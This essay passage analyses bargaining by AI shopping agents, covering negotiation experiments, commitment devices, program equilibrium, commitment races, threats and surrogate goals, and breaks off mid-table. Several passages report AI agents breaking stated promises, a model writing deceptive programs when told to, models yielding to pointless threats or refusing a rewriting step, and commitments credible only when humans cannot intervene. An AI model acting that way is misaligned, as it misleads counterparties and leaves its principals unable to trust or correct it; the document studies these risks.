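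In the older experiment, the weakest models closed more deals than most, but at thin margins, while o3 was the best at holding a price but closed fewer deals than average. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 did well at both closing deals and holding prices, and made 13.3 and 12 times GPT-3.5's total profit. Using a stronger model most clearly benefited both sides when it refused bad sales. I therefore expect replacing an incompetent agent to benefit both sides more often than replacing a competent agent with an excellent one, which may mostly change the price.

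### Losses that nobody notices

Project Deal's participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. They also ranked their results from the four runs. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher.

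Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. The ranking is weak evidence for that, because only 28 people took part. Seventeen preferred the Opus results, and at least 20 would have had to for the result to be statistically significant. If the same share of all people, 61%, preferred the Opus results, a sample of 28 would include 20 or more of them only about one time in six. Participants may also have cared more about which items they got than about two or three dollars.

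Outside an experiment, though, a buyer can't compare her results with what another agent would have got her. Baronchelli (2026) points out in *Who governs the swarm?* that people will never see most exchanges between agents, only the outcomes. A buyer with a limit of 100 who gets the bicycle for 82 has no obvious reason to complain. Suppose a better agent would save her 2.50 each time, but the prices of similar purchases vary with a standard deviation of 10 for reasons unrelated to the agent. She would need about 250 purchases with each agent to detect the difference reliably.

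If customers can't tell which agent bargains better, suppliers have little reason to improve bargaining. They will compete on things customers can see, such as the subscription price and how much effort the agent saves. Customer satisfaction doesn't prove that an agent bargains well. In Project Deal, a survey found no significant difference in satisfaction between the two models, and 46% of those asked said they would pay for a similar service.

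This conflicts with the argument about an arms race, since people who can't see an agent's quality won't pay more for it. But each argument can apply to a different side of the same sale. A retailer that negotiates thousands of times a month can compare two agents within days, while a household may never be able to. Sellers would then upgrade and buyers would not, as in the third row of the table, where the seller gains 26 and the buyer gains 10. Zhu and colleagues worry about a similar mismatch between consumers with small models on their own devices and merchants with large models in the cloud.

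Independent testing could help buyers catch up. Because so many people use the same few models, a consumer organisation could run the 500 test purchases once and publish the results for everyone. It could also replay one market with different models, as Anthropic did with the book trades. Making the tests resemble real purchases would be difficult, given how differently GPT-4.1 scored in two versions of Microsoft's price test.

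Marketplaces could also make bargaining skill matter less. Financial exchanges have faced their own arms race, over speed. In *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, Aldridge (2026) surveys that race and a proposed remedy, frequent batch auctions. These collect orders over a short interval and execute them together at one price, so arriving a fraction of a second earlier is worth little, but prices take longer to reflect new information. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) warn that markets of AI agents could increase inequality, and they consider auctions as a way to allocate resources fairly.

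An auction for common models of used bicycles would protect a buyer whose agent haggles badly, but she would still need an agent that picks the right bicycle. The auction would help less if she wanted an unusual bicycle that only one person was selling.

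## Commitments: when binding oneself pays

A buyer has to haggle when only one person is selling the bicycle she wants. Even if she is bad at haggling, she can get a good price by making herself unable to pay more. This is a *commitment*, a step that removes or penalises one's own later choices in order to change what others do.

The classic account is Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). Every price between 60 and 100 is better for both sides than no sale, so either side could give more ground, and the other side knows it. Schelling concluded that the advantage goes to whoever visibly cannot give ground, writing that "in bargaining, weakness is often strength". In one of his examples, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and makes an enforceable bet with a third party that forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for it. Paying $16,001 would then leave him worse off than not buying,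 so the seller can either accept $16,000 or keep the house.

The bet works only under three conditions. The buyer has to make it before the seller commits to a price, because if the seller has already bound himself to $19,000, the bet guarantees no sale. The seller has to know about the bet, since otherwise it limits the buyer without influencing the seller. And it has to be hard to reverse. Schelling pointed out that the seller could offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet. The third party would gain by accepting, because the bet pays nothing if the house sells for $16,000.

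Human negotiators often commit themselves less formally. Union officials who want $2 and expect an offer of $1.60 may persuade their members that anything much below $2 would be a failure. The officials then can't accept much less without risking their own positions. Negotiators can also commit themselves by sending an agent with instructions that can't be changed, as in strategic delegation.

### When both sides commit

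The seller can use the same tactic. Suppose each agent decides before the talks, without knowing the other's decision, whether to stay flexible or commit to taking 35 of the 40. A committed buyer's agent pays at most 65, and a committed seller's agent accepts no less than 95. The table lists the buyer's gain first, then the seller's.

| | Seller's agent flexible | Seller's agent committed |
|---|---|---|
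| Buyer's agent flexible | 20, 20 | 5, 35 |
| Buyer's agent committed | 35, 5 | 0, 0 |

This game has two lopsided equilibria, in which one agent commits and the other gives way. The committed agent would lose 15 by becoming flexible, and the flexible one would lose 5 by committing too. The payoffs don't determine which agent gets the 35, but convention sometimes does. For example, customers expect a shop with price tags to hold its prices.

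There is also a symmetric equilibrium in which both agents commit at random. Let q be the probability that the other side commits. Committing earns 35(1 − q) on average, and staying flexible earns 5q + 20(1 − q). An agent will randomise only if these averages are equal, which happens when q is 3/4. Both agents then commit with probability 9/16, so the talks fail 56% of the time. Each side expects to gain 35 × 1/4 = 8.75, less than half of the 20 each would get if both stayed flexible.

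Committing to smaller demands does less damage. If each agent can commit to taking k of the 40, where k is between 20 and 40, the same calculation shows that each commits with probability q = (k − 20)/20. With k = 25, each agent commits a quarter of the time, the talks fail about 6% of the time, and each side expects 18.75.

The symmetric case is especially relevant when copies of one model represent both sides, because the copies differ only in their roles and instructions. Unless they have learned a convention, such as letting the seller commit, they have no obvious way to settle on an equilibrium where only one side commits. If they reason identically and don't randomise, either both stay flexible or both commit and get nothing.

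### What software adds

Software can make Schelling's conditions easier to meet because it can commit quickly, disclose its code to the other side and carry out a rule without further approval.

The simplest commitment device is a spending limit. If the buyer's payment account blocks any transfer above 65, her agent cannot pay 90, however persuasive the seller is. But she can probably raise the limit from her phone, and a seller who knows this will tell the agent to ask her. A limit that took a week to change would be a stronger commitment, but she would lose the bicycle if the seller would not accept less than 70.

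A *smart contract* is harder to undo. It is a program, usually on a blockchain (a shared record that no single party controls), that holds money and pays it out by fixed rules. The buyer could deposit 35 and forfeit it if she pays more than 65 for the bicycle. This is like Schelling's bet, but without a third party whom the seller could pay to cancel it. However, it works only if the program receives the true price. If the seller held out for 90, he and the buyer could report a price of 65 and settle the other 25 in cash, and both would be better off than with no sale.

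Smart contracts are better at guaranteeing a payment than at preventing one, because they can hold the money until the bicycle arrives. A reliable promise to pay can also make a sale possible, which benefits both sides, whereas refusing to pay more than 65 only shifts surplus from the seller to the buyer.

Suppose the buyer and seller have agreed on a price of 80 but live far apart, and each has to send their half before seeing whether the other has. The item is worth 100 to the buyer and 60 to the seller.

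| | Seller sends the bicycle | Seller keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays | 20, 20 | −80, 80 |
| Buyer doesn't pay | 100, −60 | 0, 0 |

This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but if both cheat, they lose a deal worth 20 to each. An unconditional promise doesn't help, because if the buyer is certain to pay, the seller gains most by keeping both the money and the bicycle. A conditional commitment ("I will pay if you send it") is enough, as *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) points out. The learning agents in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) have a similar device, which binds them to a joint plan only if they all agree to it.

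### Programs that read each other

Programs can make conditional commitments by reading each other's code. In Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004), each player submits a program that chooses a move after reading the other player's program. Suppose a program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. In the bicycle example, the buyer cooperates by paying and the seller by sending the bicycle. If both submit this program, the texts match and each gains 20. If the buyer submits anything else, the seller's program keeps the bicycle and the buyer gets at most zero. The same is true for the seller, so neither can gain by changing only their own program. Tennenholtz calls this a *program equilibrium*. The two sides cooperate even though they deal with each other only once and have no court to turn to.

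He also proved, much more generally, that an outcome can be a program equilibrium if it gives each player at least as much as the others could hold that player down to. In the bicycle example, either side can hold the other's gain to zero by refusing to trade, so every price from 60 to 100 qualifies. Two matching programs that trade at 95 are as stable as two that trade at 80. Readable code can therefore ensure that both sides carry out a deal, but it doesn't settle the price, and each side would like to write the program that both submit.

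Requiring identical text also makes the arrangement fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that adding a comment, which does not change what the program does, is enough to turn cooperation into defection. Programs from two different companies would almost never match.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) replaces matching with mathematical proof. Its programs cooperate if they can prove that the other program will cooperate with them, so a cheat can't exploit them. Two such programs might seem to be stuck, since each needs a proof about the other. A result in logic called Löb's theorem solves this. It applies to any statement P. If a proof system can show that P would be true if P were provable, then it can prove P. The argument goes as follows:

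1. Let P be "both programs cooperate".
2. If there is a proof of P, each program will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. The programs' code is enough to show this.
3. By Löb's theorem, there is therefore a proof of P.
4. Both programs find it and cooperate.

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) show in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that intuition is a poor guide to such programs. Suppose a program cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Two copies of it defect against each other if they can search through long enough proofs, even though the rule sounds more generous. This follows from the same argument, with "both programs defect" as P. If proofs are limited to ten characters, the program can't even prove that an opponent written to always defect will defect, so it cooperates with that opponent.

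*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) uses simulation instead. Its program cooperates outright with a small probability. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would act against it and does the same. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other, which simulates the first, and so on until one of the simulated copies cooperates outright and the others copy it. If the probability is 5%, this takes about 20 runs on average. A buyer's program that never pays would get the bicycle free 5% of the time, for an average gain of 5. Honest trade earns 20, so cheating would pay only if the probability were above 20%.

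*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) reports that programs that use proofs can also cooperate with programs that use simulation. But proving what a large neural network will do may be impossible, according to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024). Simulation may never end when there are three players, because each simulation can start nearly two more on average.

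Language models can read short strategic programs fairly well. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) showed models 239 programs for playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate throughout ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time when the programs' descriptive names and comments were missing, and 84% when every name was scrambled. In the bicycle example, the seller gains 20 if the buyer pays and loses 60 if she doesn't, so he should send the bicycle only if he is at least 75% sure that her program will pay. An accuracy of 88% seems good enough for that, although the test programs weren't written to fool the reader. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had Kimi K2, a Chinese open model, write programs that competed with each other. When told to deceive, it wrote programs that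 used feints, but they didn't do much better than their opponents.

### Racing to commit

If committing first is so valuable, agents may commit before they have thought enough. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, worries that this could be disastrous for very capable AI systems. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some agents choose purely by expected consequences and ignore how their present options came about.
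2. Such an agent gives in to a commitment it has learned about whenever resisting would be worse. If the other side has committed to taking 35, it accepts 5.
3. It also makes such commitments itself when it expects others to give in.
4. Each agent therefore wants to commit before it learns of the other's commitment.
5. Committing early means committing with less knowledge and less thought.
6. Agents that commit in ignorance of each other can lock in an outcome that is terrible for both.

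This can happen even when both agents mean well. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullying but define it by different theories of fair bargaining. In the earlier example with a shop charging 90, Nash's rule gave a price of 75 and Rubinstein's game gave about 79. If the buyer's agent considers 75 fair and has bound itself to pay no more, while the seller's agent considers 79 fair and has bound itself to accept no less, there is no sale.

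One objection is that intelligent agents would see the danger and think longer before committing. Kokotajlo replies that they would still commit too early, because each gains by committing sooner even though all would benefit from waiting. Another objection is that ruinous threats and fights are fairly rare among people. He answers that AI systems can bind themselves just by changing their code, that others may find such commitments easier to believe, and that people do fight where no authority can stop them. He says he holds his claims weakly.

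The argument is less worrying for shopping agents. A bicycle buyer can overrule her agent or find another seller, and Kokotajlo accepts that concern for reputation usually prevents such behaviour when stakes are low. The second premise is also doubtful for current models. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) reviews earlier experiments and reports that language models, like people, tend to reject very unequal offers unless told to act as pure maximisers. If the seller knows that the buyer's agent will refuse 5 out of 40, he has no reason to commit to taking 35. But refusing unfair offers is also a kind of commitment, and it can fail when the two sides disagree about what is fair, as with 75 and 79.

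Commitment races have no generally accepted solution. A 2025 forum post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argued that a superintelligent AI could avoid the problem by making its own commitment before simulating the other side. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, but still thought the proposal might keep a small overlap between two sides' demands from becoming a disaster. A marketplace could instead impose a waiting period, during which each side sees the other's commitment and can withdraw its own. That would give the agents committed to 75 and 79 a chance to relent, but each would want the other to relent first.

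Commitments also give principals a reason to remove human oversight. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that a commitment may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene. But this also prevents humans from correcting a mistaken commitment. The report gives the light-hearted example of Red Lobster's "Endless Shrimp" offer, which has been partly blamed for the restaurant chain's bankruptcy.

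### Can language-model agents commit?

An agent built on a language model is much harder to inspect than the short programs in these theorems, because its behaviour depends on its hidden prompt, billions of numerical weights and the software around them. *Conditional Recall* (2025) lists incomplete inspection and later modification among the obstacles to commitments made in code. Some chips can sign a statement of which software they are running, which would help a seller check a buyer's agent, but the buyer could still replace that agent with another.

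The seller may also be able to talk the agent out of its position, so a commitment requires more than an agent that is usually firm. Suppose the agent has orders not to pay more than 65, and the seller thinks it might give in and pay 90 if he holds out. Accepting 65 gains him 5, and getting 90 would gain him 30. Even if he would lose the sale whenever the agent stood firm, he should hold out if the chance of success is more than one in six. If the offer of 65 stays open, any chance is worth trying.

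Some older models did not hold firm. In one condition of *LLM Rationalis?*, negotiators could exchange only price offers. People scored about 0.60 to 0.65 on the study's index of rigidity, while GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.04. But GPT-4o-mini scored 0.71 as a seller, and newer models such as GPT-5.5 have held their prices well in other tests.

A limit outside the model is more dependable. Albayaydh and Zhao built software that checks agents' messages against the rules of a negotiation before delivering them. A similar check could block every offer above 65, however good the seller's arguments were. MCP and A2A, the standards that agents use to connect to tools and to one another, provide no such guarantee. They specify how messages travel but don't check whether the resulting deal makes sense.

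Keeping a promise is a different test from holding a price, and models vary widely on it. *When Agents Lie* (2026) measured how often agents broke their stated commitments in several games, each played by copies of one model.

| Game | GPT | Claude | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a restaurant bill | 97% | 27% | 98% |
| Using a common resource | 74% | 54% | 10% |
| Volunteering at a cost to oneself | 29% | 62% | 66% |

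Each model kept its promises much more often in some games than in others, and a different model was the most reliable in each of these three games. Knowing which model an agent uses is therefore a poor basis for trusting its promises.

### Contracts between agents

Enforcement can replace trust. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a board game. Two copies of the same model each try to reach a goal, using up a chip of the right colour for every square. They start with different colours, so they often need each other's help. In the main version of the game, players can make unenforced promises to supply chips for some of each other's later moves. On average across six models, players failed to supply 32% of the promised chips when they were due. The rate was 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 94% for the small open model Qwen-3-30B.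 Players sometimes ran out of chips, so not every failure was a deliberate breach.

The researchers then let players negotiate a contract before the game. In one version, a separate model turned the agreement into a list of who would pay for which squares, and the game's software made the payments automatically. In another, the negotiation itself served as the contract, and the separate model reread it at each turn to decide whether it covered the proposed move. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal this often:

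| Contract | Both players reached the goal |
|---|---|
| None | 61% |
| Plain language | 46% |
| Turned into code | 79% |

The plain-language contracts seem to have given players false confidence. Each player needed two chips from the other, but both types of contract covered only about 1.3 squares per player. Players with plain-language contracts arranged less additional help than players whose contracts were in code. When they declined to trade, they reasoned that the contract made a trade unnecessary 94% of the time, compared with 74% for players with code contracts.

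On boards where one player could reach the goal alone, the coded contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68% and did not significantly change the stronger player's. In a third version, players could instead agree to transfer up to 20 points to each other for reaching the goal. Stronger players who made take-it-or-leave-it demands secured an average of 7.4 points more than they promised to give. That resembles Schelling's tactic, although nothing prevented those players from backing down. The experiment used mostly older models, and all but one model played each board only once.

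*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a larger benefit from contracts when different models played each other in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. In the contract condition, each agent proposed a contract with payments that depended on what the players did. The agents voted on the proposals, and the winning contract took effect if they accepted it. Agents achieved 7% of the possible gain from cooperation without contracts, 80% with them, and 70% when they could instead hand their decisions to a mediator with published rules.

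Models did not gain equally from contracts, so an agent that can rely on a contract still has to negotiate good terms. On a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14 under contracts, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice".

In both experiments, the software could detect every move. In a real sale, a program can release the buyer's money when a courier confirms delivery, but it can't easily detect a cracked frame. Buyers and sellers rely on the law for disputes about such defects.

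### When an agent's word binds its principal

In the United States, software can make a binding contract. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that every state except New York had adopted by 2021, covers "electronic agents", programs that act without a person reviewing each step. Two such agents can form a contract even if no human knew what they were doing, and an agent can also form a contract with a person. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also protects contracts made by electronic agents, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound.

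If the buyer privately tells her agent not to go above 70 and it accepts 95, she may still owe 95. Under the official comments on the model law, the program is a tool, and the person who uses it is responsible for the results. But under general contract law, a seller usually can't enforce a deal if he knew that the other side had made a serious mistake. Courts have had few chances to apply these rules to language models, which can misunderstand instructions or be tricked into ignoring them.

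The model law also protects people who make an error when dealing with someone else's program. If the seller types 60 instead of 90 and the buyer's agent gives him no chance to correct it, he may be able to cancel the deal if he acts promptly. If the agent makes the error, the buyer has to rely on the general law of mistake.

The best-known ruling on a company's liability for what its chatbot says is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. The airline's policy didn't allow this, and it refused to pay, suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The ruling is a limited guide to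 negotiating agents because it doesn't bind other courts and rests on negligent misrepresentation (carelessly giving false information) rather than on a contract made by the chatbot.

These laws make an agent's promises more credible than its refusals. Once the buyer's agent has agreed to pay 80, the seller can try to enforce the deal. But if the agent has only said it will never pay more than 70, the buyer can still offer 80 a minute later, and the seller has no reason to object. To make a refusal credible, the buyer needs something like Schelling's bet or a limit she can't easily change.

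A seller also needs to know that the buyer authorised the agent to pay. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025 with more than 60 partner organisations, addresses this with *mandates*, which are cryptographically signed digital records. In the original design, a buyer who is present signs a mandate for the exact goods and price. If she wants the agent to buy in her absence, she signs one in advance that sets conditions such as a maximum price. The payment network receives another mandate, which shows that an AI agent is involved and whether the buyer was present. In a dispute, these records can help show whether the agent exceeded its instructions.

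Mandates can also affect the bargaining. If the seller can read an advance mandate that allows up to 100, he learns the buyer's limit as surely as if her agent had told him. A mandate capped at 70 reveals less and looks like a commitment, but it is a weak one if she can sign another for 90 in a few seconds. She could keep her limit private by sharing the advance mandate only with her agent and showing the seller only a mandate for the final price, once they have agreed on it.

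## Threats and how to answer them

If a buyer binds herself to pay no more than 65, the most the seller can lose is the sale. A *threat*, by contrast, is a declared intention to harm the other side unless it complies, when carrying it out would also leave the threatener worse off. Suppose the buyer of the bicycle runs a small café. After agreeing on a price, the seller tells her agent that he wants another 20 and will otherwise spend 5 on fake bad reviews of the café, which would cost her 30 in lost business.

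*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a threat similarly, as a harmful action the threatener would otherwise have no interest in. The seller gains nothing from the reviews themselves. Once the buyer has refused, the seller would be 5 better off doing nothing.

| | What the seller says | Does refusing leave the buyer worse off than if he had left her alone? | Does acting on it cost him? |
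|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | "Pay another 20 or I'll post fake reviews." | Yes | Yes |
| Warning | "Fix that brake or you'll have an accident." | Not through anything he does | No |
| Promise | "Pay another 20 and I'll fit new tyres." | No | Yes, if she agrees |
| Walking away | "If you won't pay 60, I'll sell to the dealer." | No | No |

A warning can also be about what the speaker himself will do, as long as he would do it anyway. A seller who says he reports forged banknotes to the police is giving a warning if he always reports them. Promises and threats both depend on the listener believing that the speaker will accept a loss. The speaker has to take that loss when a promise works, but with a threat he faces it only if the listener doesn't comply.

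### Harm compared with what?

Whether a threat harms the buyer depends on the *baseline*, the position she would otherwise be in. People often disagree about what that position is.

A buyer who finds that the frame is cracked might ask for 20 back and say she will otherwise post a bad review. If she would post it anyway, she is giving a warning. If she would rather not spend her evening writing it, and mentions it only to get the money, it looks like a threat, because posting it would leave both her and the seller worse off. Many people would still call it fair, because they don't think a seller is entitled to hide a cracked frame. Almost everyone would consider it a threat if the review were false.

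A threat to sue is harder to classify. Suppose the seller tells the buyer that she still owes him 20 and that he will sue, although suing would cost him more than he could recover. If she does owe the money, the right baseline is her position after paying, and the lawsuit mostly returns her to it. If he invented the debt, he could send the same message and face the same costs, but the threat would be extortion. An agent that sees only the message can't tell whether the debt is real.

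Suppose a delivery company tells a bicycle shop that it will cancel next month's order unless the price falls. If the company hasn't signed a contract, it is only declining to trade. If it has, cancelling breaks the contract and leaves the shop with less than it was entitled to. If there is no contract but the shop bought stock because the company had ordered every month for years, whether cancelling is a threat depends on whether the baseline is the law or normal practice.

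Under some baselines, even ordinary hard bargaining counts as a threat. If a buyer has committed to paying 65 and the seller refuses, the seller gains nothing and the buyer doesn't get the bicycle. The seller is no worse off than with no deal, but 20 worse off than with a sale at 80. Two agents with different baselines can each conclude that the other is making the threat, so an instruction to "refuse threats" is incomplete unless it specifies what each side is entitled to.

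### When threatening pays

Suppose the seller of the bicycle uses software that posts the reviews automatically unless he receives 20, so he can't back down. He sends the same threat to many buyers, and a share *g* of them give in. He gains 20 from each buyer who gives in and spends 5 on each one who doesn't, so his average profit per buyer is 20*g* − 5(1 − *g*), or 25*g* − 5. The threats are profitable if *g* is above 1/5. If 10% give in, he loses 2.50 per buyer, and if half do, he gains 7.50.

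A threat is profitable on average when the share of targets who give in is above cost/(demand + cost), where cost is the cost of carrying out the threat. For a demand of 20, if a language model cuts the cost of writing the threatened reviews from 5 to 1, the threshold drops from 20% to about 5%. Making harm cheaper therefore makes threats profitable against groups in which most people refuse.

If the seller isn't bound to carry out his threat, he loses nothing when the buyer refuses, because he can drop the matter. But then she has less reason to pay. She loses 20 by giving in and 30 if he posts the reviews, so paying makes sense only if she thinks he is more than two-thirds likely to post them. A seller who will never deal with her again has no reason to spend the 5, so a threatener needs some form of commitment or a reputation to protect.

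### One model, one answer

When people answer threats for themselves, one person's choice has little effect on whether threatening everybody is profitable. But many agents share a model, so they may answer alike, and together their answers can have a much larger effect. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives a mild example of how alike copies can be. Of 30 agents that began building a game at the same time, 18 gave their code branch the same name.

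Suppose one model runs 72 of every 100 buyers' agents, which was the share of agent requests that Meta's assistant Muse had in October 2026. If half of all agents give in to threats, the seller earns 7.50 per target by threatening everybody. If the developer of the dominant model makes it refuse every threat, and half of the other 28 agents still give in, only 14% of all agents give in and the seller loses 1.50 per target. If the developer instead made the model give in to every threat, threatening everybody would be very profitable.

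This protection extends to other companies' customers only if the seller can't tell the models apart. If he can, he will leave the 72 alone and threaten the other 28, still earning 7.50 from each. A small developer whose agents look like everyone else's also has little reason to make them refuse. Its choice barely changes how many threats people send, and refusing makes its own customers lose 30 instead of 20 each time they are threatened.

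Shared models also let a threatener rehearse on a copy of the buyer's agent, so he can find a message that works without posting any reviews. If the copy refuses every threat, he learns that the policy is firm, which makes it easier to believe than a person's claim to be stubborn. But he may also be able to bypass the agent by phoning the café and threatening the owner.

### The case for never giving in

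Once the seller has bound himself and sent the threat, paying costs the agent less than refusing. But a policy of always refusing may prevent most threats, because a seller who knows about it can only lose 5 by making one.

Suppose agents that pay when threatened receive ten threats per 1,000 purchases, while agents known to refuse receive one. If each threat costs the principal 20 when the agent pays and 30 when it refuses, paying costs 200 in total and refusing costs 30. At these costs per threat, refusing is better as long as it prevents more than a third of the threats. Like any commitment, the policy works only if the other side knows about it in advance.

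However, some people carry out threats even when doing so isn't profitable. They may be angry, misinformed about the agent's policy, or trying to frighten the next target. If the reviews would cost the café 300 instead of 30, the one remaining threat per 1,000 purchases costs more than paying off all ten, and refusing is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 93% of threats. Refusing small threats and giving in only to very damaging ones is a compromise, but it rewards threateners for making their threats more damaging.

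To refuse a threat, an agent must also recognise it. Baumann, a researcher on risks of extreme suffering, writes in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* that it is quite difficult to distinguish threats from mutually beneficial trade. An agent that is too quick to refuse will ignore the seller who really is owed 20 and end up in court, while one that is too slow to refuse will pay anyone who words a demand politely. A dishonest counterparty can exploit either error, for example by calling an ordinary final offer a threat so that the agent breaks off talks.

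The other side may also have committed first. If the seller set up his software before he could learn the buyer's policy, her policy can't influence him, and she loses 30 instead of 20. She could tell her agent to give in only if the other side was already bound, but then every threatener would hurry to bind himself, as in a commitment race.

Baumann adds that threateners lose out when someone adopts a refusal policy, so they have a reason to punish anyone who does, to discourage others. He doesn't consider this objection decisive and thinks such policies may still be valuable.

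For a shopping agent, I think refusing to give in to threats is a sensible default, since the threatened harm is usually modest and the buyer can turn to the marketplace or the police. The agent should also have a rule for passing disputed debts to the buyer, who knows whether she owes the money. Refusal usually deters threats, but that is much less reassuring when a threat would be catastrophic if carried out.

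### Surrogate goals

Another approach accepts that agents may face threats and tries to make those threats harmless if they are carried out. Caspar Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann published it in 2017 under the name *surrogate goals*, according to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that researches how to prevent conflict between AI systems. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda written for the Effective Altruism Foundation, later included surrogate goals in a wider search for ways to avoid conflict between AI systems powerful enough to transform society. It treats the credibility of threats, and of refusals to give in to them, as a central issue.

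A surrogate goal is an extra goal that a principal gives an agent so that threats will target it instead of something she cares about. Baumann's example is a strong wish to prevent the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Oesterheld and colleagues use a more practical one, in which the agent dislikes seeing the threatener burn money. In the case of the café, it would work like this:

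1. The seller can spend 5 on reviews that would cost the buyer 30.
2. The buyer has her agent treat "the seller burns 5 of his own money" as exactly as bad as the reviews.
3. The seller verifies that the agent really works this way.
4. He now threatens to burn 5 instead. The threat costs him the same and is just as likely to succeed.
5. If the agent gives in, he gets his 20 as before. If it refuses, he burns the 5 and the café is unharmed.

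| | Agent gives in | Agent refuses and the seller carries out the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Threat of fake reviews | Buyer −20, seller +20 | Buyer −30, seller −5 |
| Threat to burn money | Buyer −20, seller +20 | Buyer 0, seller −5 |

A surrogate goal protects the buyer against the worst outcome, but she still loses money whenever her agent gives in. Unlike a refusal policy, it takes nothing from the seller, so he has no reason to resist it. In step 4, however, he is indifferent between the two threats. The agent could be slightly more willing to give in to the harmless one, to give him a reason to prefer it.

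Baumann lists several conditions for this to work. The new goal must not interfere with ordinary behaviour, which is why he chose an object that practically never occurs. Threats against the new goal must be hard to combine with the original threat, since a seller who wants to apply more pressure might threaten both reviews and burning. The seller must also believe that the agent has the goal. Once an agent has acquired it, the agent has a reason to hide it, because anyone who knows about it can use it to make threats. It is therefore easier to announce the change beforehand or build the goal in from the start.

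The hardest condition to meet is that the surrogate goal should make threatening neither more nor less attractive. If threatening becomes less attractive, threateners have a reason to punish the change, and if it becomes more attractive, the buyer will face more threats. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models what happens when only the threatener knows what each kind of threat would cost him. Suppose one seller already owns fake accounts and can post the reviews for 2, while another fears prosecution and counts their cost as 8. The first seller will go on threatening reviews, because they cost him less than burning 5. For the second, threatening reviews is worthwhile only if at least 29% of targets give in, but threatening to burn 5 requires only 20%. If a quarter of targets give in, the surrogate goal gives the second seller a reason to make threats that he didn't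 have before.

### Can a language model have a surrogate goal?

Oesterheld and colleagues tested this on models that are now more than two years old, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours unless a restaurant owner buys a listing in its directory. In the other version, it threatens to burn the same amount of money. The aim was for a model to give in to the threat to burn money exactly as often as it had given in to the ordinary threat.

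Simply explaining the idea in the prompt worked poorly. Two other methods did much better. One was fine-tuning, which here meant training the model further on examples of the desired responses. The other split the job into three separate requests to the model. The first asked whether the message contained a threat to burn money, the second asked the model to rewrite it as the ordinary threat, and the third asked for a response to the rewritten version. Since the third request left out the original message, the model couldn't reason that burning money was harmless.

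The researchers used 1,216 further scenarios to check whether models began protecting money from fire when nobody was making a threat. The three-step method changed behaviour by at most 1% to 5%, depending on the model. Fine-tuning changed it by about 9%, and the simple prompt changed it by just over 5% if the model reasoned first and more than 10% if it didn't. The three-step method therefore looks best overall, although GPT-3.5 refused to do the rewriting so often that it produced results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

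Two problems in preliminary tests matter more for ordinary agents. Some models never gave in to any threat. Others, including strong ones, often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 baking pineapple pizzas, as readily as to real ones. The researchers had to rewrite their prompts to get varied and sensible behaviour. A model that gives in to pointless threats is easy to exploit, because the threatener can pick a threat that costs almost nothing to carry out. If carrying out the threat costs 0.10, demanding 20 is profitable once one target in 200 gives in.

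In these tests the models could only give in or refuse, and nobody tested whether real threateners would switch to burning money. To switch, they would have to understand and believe the arrangement, which someone selling a used bicycle seems unlikely to do.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A *Pareto improvement* makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Two agents heading for a costly clash would like to find one, but they may disagree about what would happen without it. If each expects the other to give way, neither sees a compromise as an improvement. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for changes to agents' instructions that leave every principal at least as well off as under the original instructions, however the agents would have bargained. They call such a change *safe* because nobody has to predict the bargaining.

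In the example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each leaves the decision to a commission. The table gives the first country's payoff and then the second's.

| | Second country demands the desert | Second country holds back |
|---|---|---|
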